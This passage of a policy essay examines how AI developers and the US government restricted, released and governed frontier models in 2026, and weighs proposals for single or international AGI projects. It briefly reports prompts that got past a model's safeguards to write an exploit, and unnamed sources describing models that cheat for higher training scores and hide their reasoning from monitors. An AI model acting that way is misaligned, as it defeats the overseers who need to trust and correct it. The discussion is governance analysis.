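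The security argument depends on a head start. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and some of them might release their models without safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that this level was 6 to 12 months away for other developers. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the main difficulty had become checking, disclosing and repairing them.

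Suppose the partners know of 10,000 serious flaws and can repair 1,000 a month. If attackers get a similar model after six months, 4,000 flaws will still be open. If they get it after twelve, none will be. Doubling the repair rate would fix as many flaws as doubling the head start. That is a reason to give the model to more people who fix software, even though every additional user adds some risk of a leak or misuse.

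In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to the programme, bringing the total to roughly 200. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if the number was only 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand.

### Public release, with the hacking skills held back

In the same June announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for general release. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public one week later, on 9 June, nine weeks after the launch of Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had initially held that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

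The most likely explanation is that Anthropic gave up precision. It had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, but Fable 5's were strong and deliberately imprecise. Separate AI systems called *classifiers* look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outside participants in a paid search for weaknesses found no *universal jailbreak*, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, in over 1,000 hours of testing. British government testers made progress towards one in a short trial.

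Anthropic offered the model underlying Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards as Claude Mythos 5, but only to Glasswing partners at first. The public therefore waited nine weeks for most of the model's abilities and got almost none of the cybersecurity ability that had justified the restriction. In its technical report on the two models, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because Opus 4.8 was answering those requests. On 6 October, six months after the first announcement, Anthropic opened three levels of access to its models' hacking skills for security professionals who apply and qualify.

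Anthropic also tried to keep the know-how from spreading by having the classifiers divert requests that look like *distillation*, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. Anthropic said it had found large-scale attempts to do this for models in authoritarian countries, and it feared that the copies would lack safeguards. The security concern is real, but the block also protects Anthropic from competitors who pose no such danger.

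### How large the jump was

Restricting a model also delays its harmless uses, so the case for restriction depends on how dangerous the model is. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on 11 June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review treats finding a flaw and writing an *exploit*, the code that takes advantage of it, as separate skills, since an attacker needs both.

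Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of this skill, and put the model seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a step up over earlier models and a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

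The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. At 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, had already used several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

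This evidence supports a temporary restriction on exploit writing. If the trend had continued, other leading models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using Epoch AI's range. Anthropic's own forecast implies December 2026 to June 2027. Either way, the head start would end within about a year even if Anthropic wanted to keep it, whereas AT&T could defend its telephone monopoly for decades. But a developer that keeps producing better models can restrict each new one for a time, and Anthropic expects to face the same problem again in fields other than cybersecurity.

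### A voluntary review and a compulsory shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a review that included classified tests of hacking ability. A developer whose model crossed the threshold could let officials examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Developers could decline, and officials gained no power to approve or block a release.

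Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter imposing the ban, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, three days after the launch.

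Amazon researchers had used prompts to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote one exploit. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

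Anthropic then repeated the Amazon test on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the government withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people because of a capability that was also available to them in products from Anthropic's competitors.

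Officials allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models that advanced abilities relevant to national security. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

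### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was unavailable, officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

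The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI publicly described the government's role more mildly, saying it had told officials which partners were taking part. It also said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and people defending computer systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI agreed to the request because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks.

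That judgment was correct. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cleared the model after a preview with about 20 vetted partners. The public could use it from 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*). By comparison, penicillin, the fastest of the historical cases, took nearly two years to reach American civilians. But the quick releases of 2026 only let people use the models. Both companies kept their models' trained parameters and most of their methods to themselves.

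### Who chooses the trusted partners

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could use new frontier models from both companies. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that this power had moved from the developers to the government through a programme called Gold Eagle. Officials had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, although the White House called participation voluntary.

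Both accounts could be accurate, since developers might be free to stay out of the programme while officials choose the partners of those that join. Altman's remark to his staff supports CNBC's sources, as does Anthropic's statement that it needed approval to restore access to Mythos 5 even for American organisations. A developer that had just seen the government shut down Fable 5 would also think carefully before declining to join.

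Outsiders could not check the rules because the administration did not publish its review framework. It finished the framework on 1 August and previewed it to selected technology companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that trusted-partner status may be one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America", although few people outside the administration understand the programme.

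The organisations complain that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. A company that has read the rules can design its model and launch around them, while one that has not may discover a problem when the model is finished. Publishing the rules would not remove the whole disadvantage. If a review takes $2 million of staff time, it costs 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 10 percent for one with $20 million. Few small companies can train a model that would cross the threshold today, but the number will grow as training gets cheaper. Staged access also works poorly for open-weight models, because a developer cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

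Businesses that use the models have a similar grievance, since a partner can secure and improve its products before its competitors can. Some of this advantage follows from the sensible rule of first protecting the organisations where an attack would affect the most people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Most such organisations will be large, though some are nonprofits that maintain free software. But this rule justifies early access only for defensive work, not for letting a favoured bank or software company use a general-purpose model in its ordinary business weeks before its rivals.

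The security case does not require keeping the selection of trusted partners secret either. Officials have good reason to classify the tests, because attackers could learn from them, but they could still publish who qualifies as a partner, how to apply and how long a review may last. Open rules matter more here than they did in the rationing of penicillin, because AI developers sell the access they are rationing.

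### Models that may never leave the companies

By November, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that every restricted model would reach the public. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some people in the debates wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Mills does not name her sources, and they are too few to show how common these views are.

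Anthropic said in April that it restricted Mythos Preview because people might misuse it, a risk that classifiers can reduce, however crudely. Mills's sources describe a different danger. They say the newest models are difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and they describe models that cheat to earn higher scores in training and hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Neither filtering customers' requests nor withholding the model from customers addresses this danger. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

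If the companies kept their best models to themselves, outsiders would still receive some of the results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and anyone can now use the theorem. The companies could also sell products built on these models for fields such as science or business. But they would decide which problems the models worked on, and outsiders could learn what the models were able to do only through the companies. This would fall far short of Altman's goal of putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". OpenAI could defend it as one of the periods in which resilience comes before empowerment, and Altman set no limit on how long such a period may last.

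## Plans for a single AGI project and the limits of the comparison

Anthropic and OpenAI would still be racing each other if they kept their best models to themselves. Some people want to end that race by putting all the West's most advanced AI work into one project until it has built AGI safely. In some versions of the plan, the rest of the world would then share the benefits. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, sets out the case for a single project and tentatively rejects it.

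### One project or several

Competing developers have a reason to neglect safety, because a developer that stops to test a model may lose its lead. A single project would have no Western rival, and if it pooled the West's computer chips, it might also get further ahead of China. It would then have time to pause between human-level AI and *superintelligence* (AI far beyond human ability), when safety research would be most valuable. Thieves would have fewer security systems to attack, and the government could help guard the trained parameters.

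The length of any pause depends on the size of the lead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that the United States is around seven months ahead of China. Suppose American developers would reach AGI in 30 months and Chinese developers in 37. If pooling chips in a single project cuts the American time to 24 months, the lead grows to 13 months, and the project could pause for a year and still finish first. But if China responds by merging its own projects and gets there in 31 months, the lead returns to seven months, and everyone has six months less to prepare.

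Davidson and Hadshar expect China to respond in roughly this way. They also think it would be politically harder to pause a project created to beat China, however large its lead. They doubt the other advantages too. Regulation could restrain competing companies without merging them, and companies also compete to look responsible. One big project would attract more determined spies than several smaller ones.

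Their main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. No other western organisation would have comparable models, so few outsiders would have the expertise to expose its misconduct. Competition also normally pushes companies to sell their best products, because customers would otherwise go to rivals with comparable ones, whereas a sole developer could keep its best systems for itself or the government. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, but whoever ran it could reverse that policy. Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though they are very unsure.

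In the terms used for the earlier cases, these critics accept that concentration might help now but doubt that release would follow. That is probably the right point to challenge, because the advocates' arguments about racing and security all concern the period before AGI exists.

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

One answer is to keep the monopoly but have several countries share control from the start. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a treaty based on Intelsat, the satellite consortium whose members reduced American control when they renegotiated its terms. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would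 stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

The United States would own 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train frontier models of their own, would receive 10 percent. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries could vote.

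A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release its parameters, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' consent would matter more, because the United States might have enough votes by itself. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and non-voting shares weren't counted, it would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. It would still need five of the other eight founders to agree.

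Under this plan, use of the project's models would spread because countries in good standing could buy cheap but restricted access to them. Those countries would also earn money from their shares. Control would spread among the members, who would have to replace the interim treaty within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Know-how would hardly spread, since the plan depends on stopping others from training such models.

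The founders would have stronger means of enforcement than Intelsat's European members had. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted parameters, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The chip-making countries could also refuse to supply the project.

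The member countries' kill switches and shares of the parameters would help them if the United States tried to seize the project. They would help less if it only delayed the renegotiation, because a country that used its kill switch would lose the AI as well. The smaller members would also lose bargaining power over time. The United States agreed to share Intelsat when its technical lead was shrinking, but the owner of an AGI monopoly might have superintelligence for years before new terms were due. Countries outside the founding group would have neither a kill switch nor a share of the parameters.

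MacAskill thinks the specifics of his plan are almost certainly wrong, and he worries about bureaucracy and abuse of power. He accepts the American majority because he thinks the United States would not join without it and that the most likely alternative is American control with no vote for other countries.

### Companies that anyone can invest in

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), describes a model that would rely on the stock market. One or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide can buy their shares. A single country's investors might be able to own up to 20 percent. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom considers this model close to the existing situation, which has since moved closer to it because Anthropic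 went public in the autumn of 2026.

The company would spread the use of AGI through ordinary sales, and its profits through dividends and taxes. Shareholders would gain control by voting. They would own part of the company from the start, as the members of American farm cooperatives did, so they would not have to wait for it to keep a promise. Property law is old and well tested, and Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful investors everywhere would defend the company against seizure because their own money was at stake.

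He answers the objection about inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. If all Americans owned a project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because 95.8 percent of the world's people would own nothing. For ownership of the world's stocks, it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures are close to the maximum, so the comparison is a better argument against an American national project than for the stock market.

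The comparison also assumes that investors' influence is proportional to their financial stake, which need not be true. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, that ordinary shares might carry one vote and founders' shares 1,000. If a company had 10,000 ordinary shares and 100 founders' shares, the founders would receive about 1 percent of the profits and cast about 91 percent of the votes. Insull's customers were in much the same position as the ordinary shareholders in this example when they bought his shares in the 1920s.

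Shareholders could sue if the company cheated them. Foreign governments could regulate its sales in their own countries and, as a last resort, seize any data centres there. But the host government would remain the strongest party. For example, when American officials barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a foreign shareholder would have lost access to those models despite still having the right to a dividend.

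### A lead that could grow

All these plans assume that a monopoly over AI would behave somewhat like earlier monopolies. One reason to doubt this is that AI models, unlike power stations, help to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has for years used models to speed up calculations on its chips and to write code for filtering data. He thinks models may soon be able to build their successors without human involvement.

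A rival could then fall further behind the leader in ability while staying the same number of months behind. If ability, on some suitable scale, doubles every six months, a rival three months behind has 71 percent of the leader's ability. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, a rival three months behind has only 12.5 percent.

In the historical cases, outside rivals were one of the main reasons holders gave up control. AT&T faced MCI for two decades, and MCI did not become less able to compete over that time. If the leading AI developer pulled away from everyone else, it would lose its competitors and much of its reason to sell access. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects this incentive to weaken even while several companies compete. Preparing a model for the public takes staff and computing power that a company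 could use for research, and a company that believes it is close to superintelligence may care little about this year's sales.

Companies show some signs of moving in this direction. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter in which the investment firm Situational Awareness estimated that Anthropic itself accounted for about a third of all use of its Claude models, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. The estimate doesn't measure how much this use speeds up Anthropic's research. The powerful unreleased models that Mills's sources described are another sign.

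Comparisons of public models do not yet show a growing lead, but they would miss a lead in models a company has not released. The historical cases are falsely reassuring here because in none of them, except perhaps Bell Laboratories in its best years, did keeping control make the holder better at what kept it ahead. Even Bell's research needed thousands of scientists who could leave for other companies.

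### Restrictions that electricity never needed

A model that can find weaknesses in software or help design a drug can also help a criminal, so AI developers have some reason to ask how customers will use it. Electric companies did not have to ask what their customers wanted power for. The polio vaccine is the nearest historical case, since the American government suspended it for safety reasons. But that danger came from faulty batches, which laboratories could test for, whereas a model may help someone attack a hospital even when it is working perfectly.

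Some restrictions on AI are therefore reasonable, even though most of the earlier technologies had none. But this is an argument for restricting dangerous abilities, not for concentrating everything else. Anthropic's public model Fable 5 showed that a company can sell most of a model's abilities while withholding its hacking skills.

How long a restriction works depends on how soon others catch up. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on an index of cybersecurity ability, which put it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April, scored slightly higher, at 165.

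A six-month head start is useful to people who repair software but less useful against biological weapons, because the human body can't be repaired in the same way and a vaccine for a new disease takes many months to develop and distribute. Some abilities might therefore never be safe to release, and a project that had promised to share them later would have to share the resulting medicines instead.

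It is also hard to say in advance when a restriction should end. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. A good condition for ending an agreement limiting AI would track the danger and be easy to verify, but these aims conflict. A ten-year limit is easy to verify, but AI may be no safer when it expires. A council of experts could judge the danger itself, but governments might reject its verdict. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for further development, with a right to withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances. This would at least stop a holder from saying indefinitely that it was too early, although developers might spend the fixed period preparing to race when it ended.

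### Whether regulators could keep up

The Justice Department broke up AT&T despite its size and its allies in government. A company or project with AGI might be harder to restrain. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no plan that comes close to answering this.

Part of the difficulty is that large organisations have always needed people. Bell's former employees took their knowledge to other companies, and staff anywhere can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. If AI did most of a project's work, far fewer people could do any of these things. Bostrom adds that AGI could automate police work, propaganda and much military work, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

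So far the government has had the upper hand, as its order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. This is reassuring only if the regulator and the holder remain separate. South Africa's government was slow to license a competitor for Telkom while it owned most of the company, and a government with its own AGI project would have a similar conflict of interest and far more at stake. Secrecy would make this worse. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Harry Truman, who was vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

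The strongest part of MacAskill's plan is that the holder would still depend on outsiders for chips and electricity, at least at first. Outsiders could use a kill switch or refuse to supply chips without having to win an argument with a superintelligence about what a treaty means. But leaders would have to be willing to do this early, when the evidence of wrongdoing might still be ambiguous.

### Cheaper models and open copies

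The remaining difference, how quickly AI gets cheaper, favours diffusion. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

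They calculate that the price of electricity fell 54 times more slowly over the century to 1973 than the price of a given AI score has fallen. If both prices fell at constant rates, the AI price would halve about every three months and the electricity price about every fifteen years. A family that could not afford electric light in Chicago in 1900 might have waited a generation for it, while someone who cannot afford a particular level of AI may wait only a year or two.

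Test scores don't measure finished work, which may need several attempts and a person to check the result. Nils Lehr, replying to Roodman and Bye's article, also objected that investors have covered AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price may reflect a subsidy. A modest subsidy could explain only some of a 700-fold fall. The decline also slows, from 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches a given score to 32 percent two years later, but the slower rate is still a nearly fivefold fall each year.

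Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a public closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's parameters came out in November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

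The best open-weight model is no further behind at release than it used to be. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months using a different measure, the length of task a model can complete.

Open-weight models may lag further behind closed ones in everyday usefulness than their scores suggest. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and analysing data. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks, but open-weight models struggled even with those. Still, a gap of a few months is much shorter than the decades that many households waited for a telephone.

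All this is good evidence that use will spread, but much weaker evidence that control will. People who use a model through its developer's servers can lose access overnight, and they have no say over what it will refuse to do. People who have downloaded a model control their own copy, but they usually can't build the next one. None of the 16 open-weight releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data. Each new open model also depends on a company's decision to give away something very expensive to make, and that company could change its mind.

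The fall in prices has a similar limit, because it applies to abilities that already exist. If the leading developer keeps its best model to itself, the price of last year's model can fall 13-fold without giving anyone else a say over this year's. Electricity had less of this problem, because a farm connected in 1940 got the same current that Chicago already had.

### Slowing the developer down

Four recent proposals are meant to influence what AI developers share or how fast they get ahead of everyone else. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing, external evaluators inside each company, a limit on self-improvement, and a general power to control the pace of development. Under the limit on self-improvement, a company that had trained a significantly better model could not use it to improve later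 models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend this period substantially.

The wait would slow the growth of the leader's advantage, which might give rivals and regulators time to catch up, though it would give outsiders nothing directly. Amodei would also let the government block dangerous releases and internal uses. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause. More people could then hold a developer to account than under a law that only one federal agency enforced.

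The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that a company should be designing its own regulation. Responding to Amodei's earlier essay, Karpf argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that evaluators who sit beside much better-paid employees will end up applying for jobs at the company. The November proposal partly meets this objection because the government would require the evaluators and license the organisations that test the models, but it does not specify who would pay the evaluators enough to stay independent.

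A more serious objection is that the wait is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These figures are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland supports the wait but believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, even a well-written American law could not provide enough time, and the United States would also need an agreement with China.

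Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off, which would make the waits total 84 days.

### Making release the price of going further

Patel, a podcaster, likes the waiting period but would also require the model to be available to the public throughout. No company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January and needs until 1 March to build its safeguards. Under a 90-day version of Amodei's rule, it could start using the model for research on 1 April. Under Patel's rule, it would have to wait until 30 May.

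Patel's rule is a clever way to deal with the commitment problem. Most holders have promised to share at the end, when they needed other people least. Under the rule, a company would have to make each release before it could take the next step. Outsiders would also see what the most advanced models could do before those models had built anything better.

Patel responds to the worry about dangerous models by arguing that a model too dangerous for the public is surely too dangerous to build its own successor. This is convincing if the danger is that the model will deceive or disobey people, but less so if the danger is misuse. A model might do exactly what its developer wanted and still be able to teach a stranger to make a biological weapon. The company could be right to use that model in the laboratory and withhold it from the public, but under Patel's rule it would have a reason to release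 the model before the safeguards were ready, because every day spent on them would delay its research.

Three months of public use might also reveal little about how a model behaves when it does AI research. AdamYedidia, who otherwise finds the proposal convincing, doubts that a release without incidents would show this. Patel would let companies make the public version refuse to do such research, so that it doesn't help foreign rivals. Public use of that version would not test the ability that makes self-improvement dangerous.

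### A public laboratory and a share for every country

Neither waiting rule would spread the knowledge of how to build a frontier model beyond the companies. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski wants to spread it through a "research commons", a shared laboratory with public and philanthropic money, large computers and access to the best models. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he argues that scientists should be able to work at the frontier without joining one of a few secretive companies. He points to the internet, which grew quickly because researchers had built it on open standards that anyone could use without permission.

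Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and admits that a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. Even at $2 billion, one model would cost more than thirty times what the National Science Foundation spent on its main internet network in seven and a half years, ignoring inflation. Konwinski hopes that having less money would push researchers towards new methods. That may happen, but if the leading companies' private models are speeding up their research, the commons could fall further behind each year. Although it could hardly compete with the companies, it would still be worth having as a place to train independent experts, whom every other plan needs to check what the companies say.

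The shared benefits would go to people who will never train a model. In MacAskill's plan, countries in good standing would get 10 percent of the shares, half divided equally among them and half divided by population. Suppose the project paid its shareholders $1 trillion a year and 190 countries, with 8 billion people, qualified. A country of 20 million people would receive about $388 million, or $19 a person. Smaller countries would get more per person, and the most populous countries little more than $6. These dividends are a modest return for giving up the right to build frontier AI, though the cheap access to models might be worth far more. If AGI made the world economy many times larger, the dividends could also grow.

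The most serious weakness of MacAskill's plan is that the poorest countries would give up something immediately and receive most of their reward later, from an organisation they could not punish. COVAX had signed contracts and donors' money, but it still had to wait behind richer buyers when vaccines were scarce. MacAskill's plan gives these countries shares in advance, which is better than a promise of surplus doses. But they would hold no kill switch and no part of the encrypted parameters, so they would have to hope the founders kept paying.
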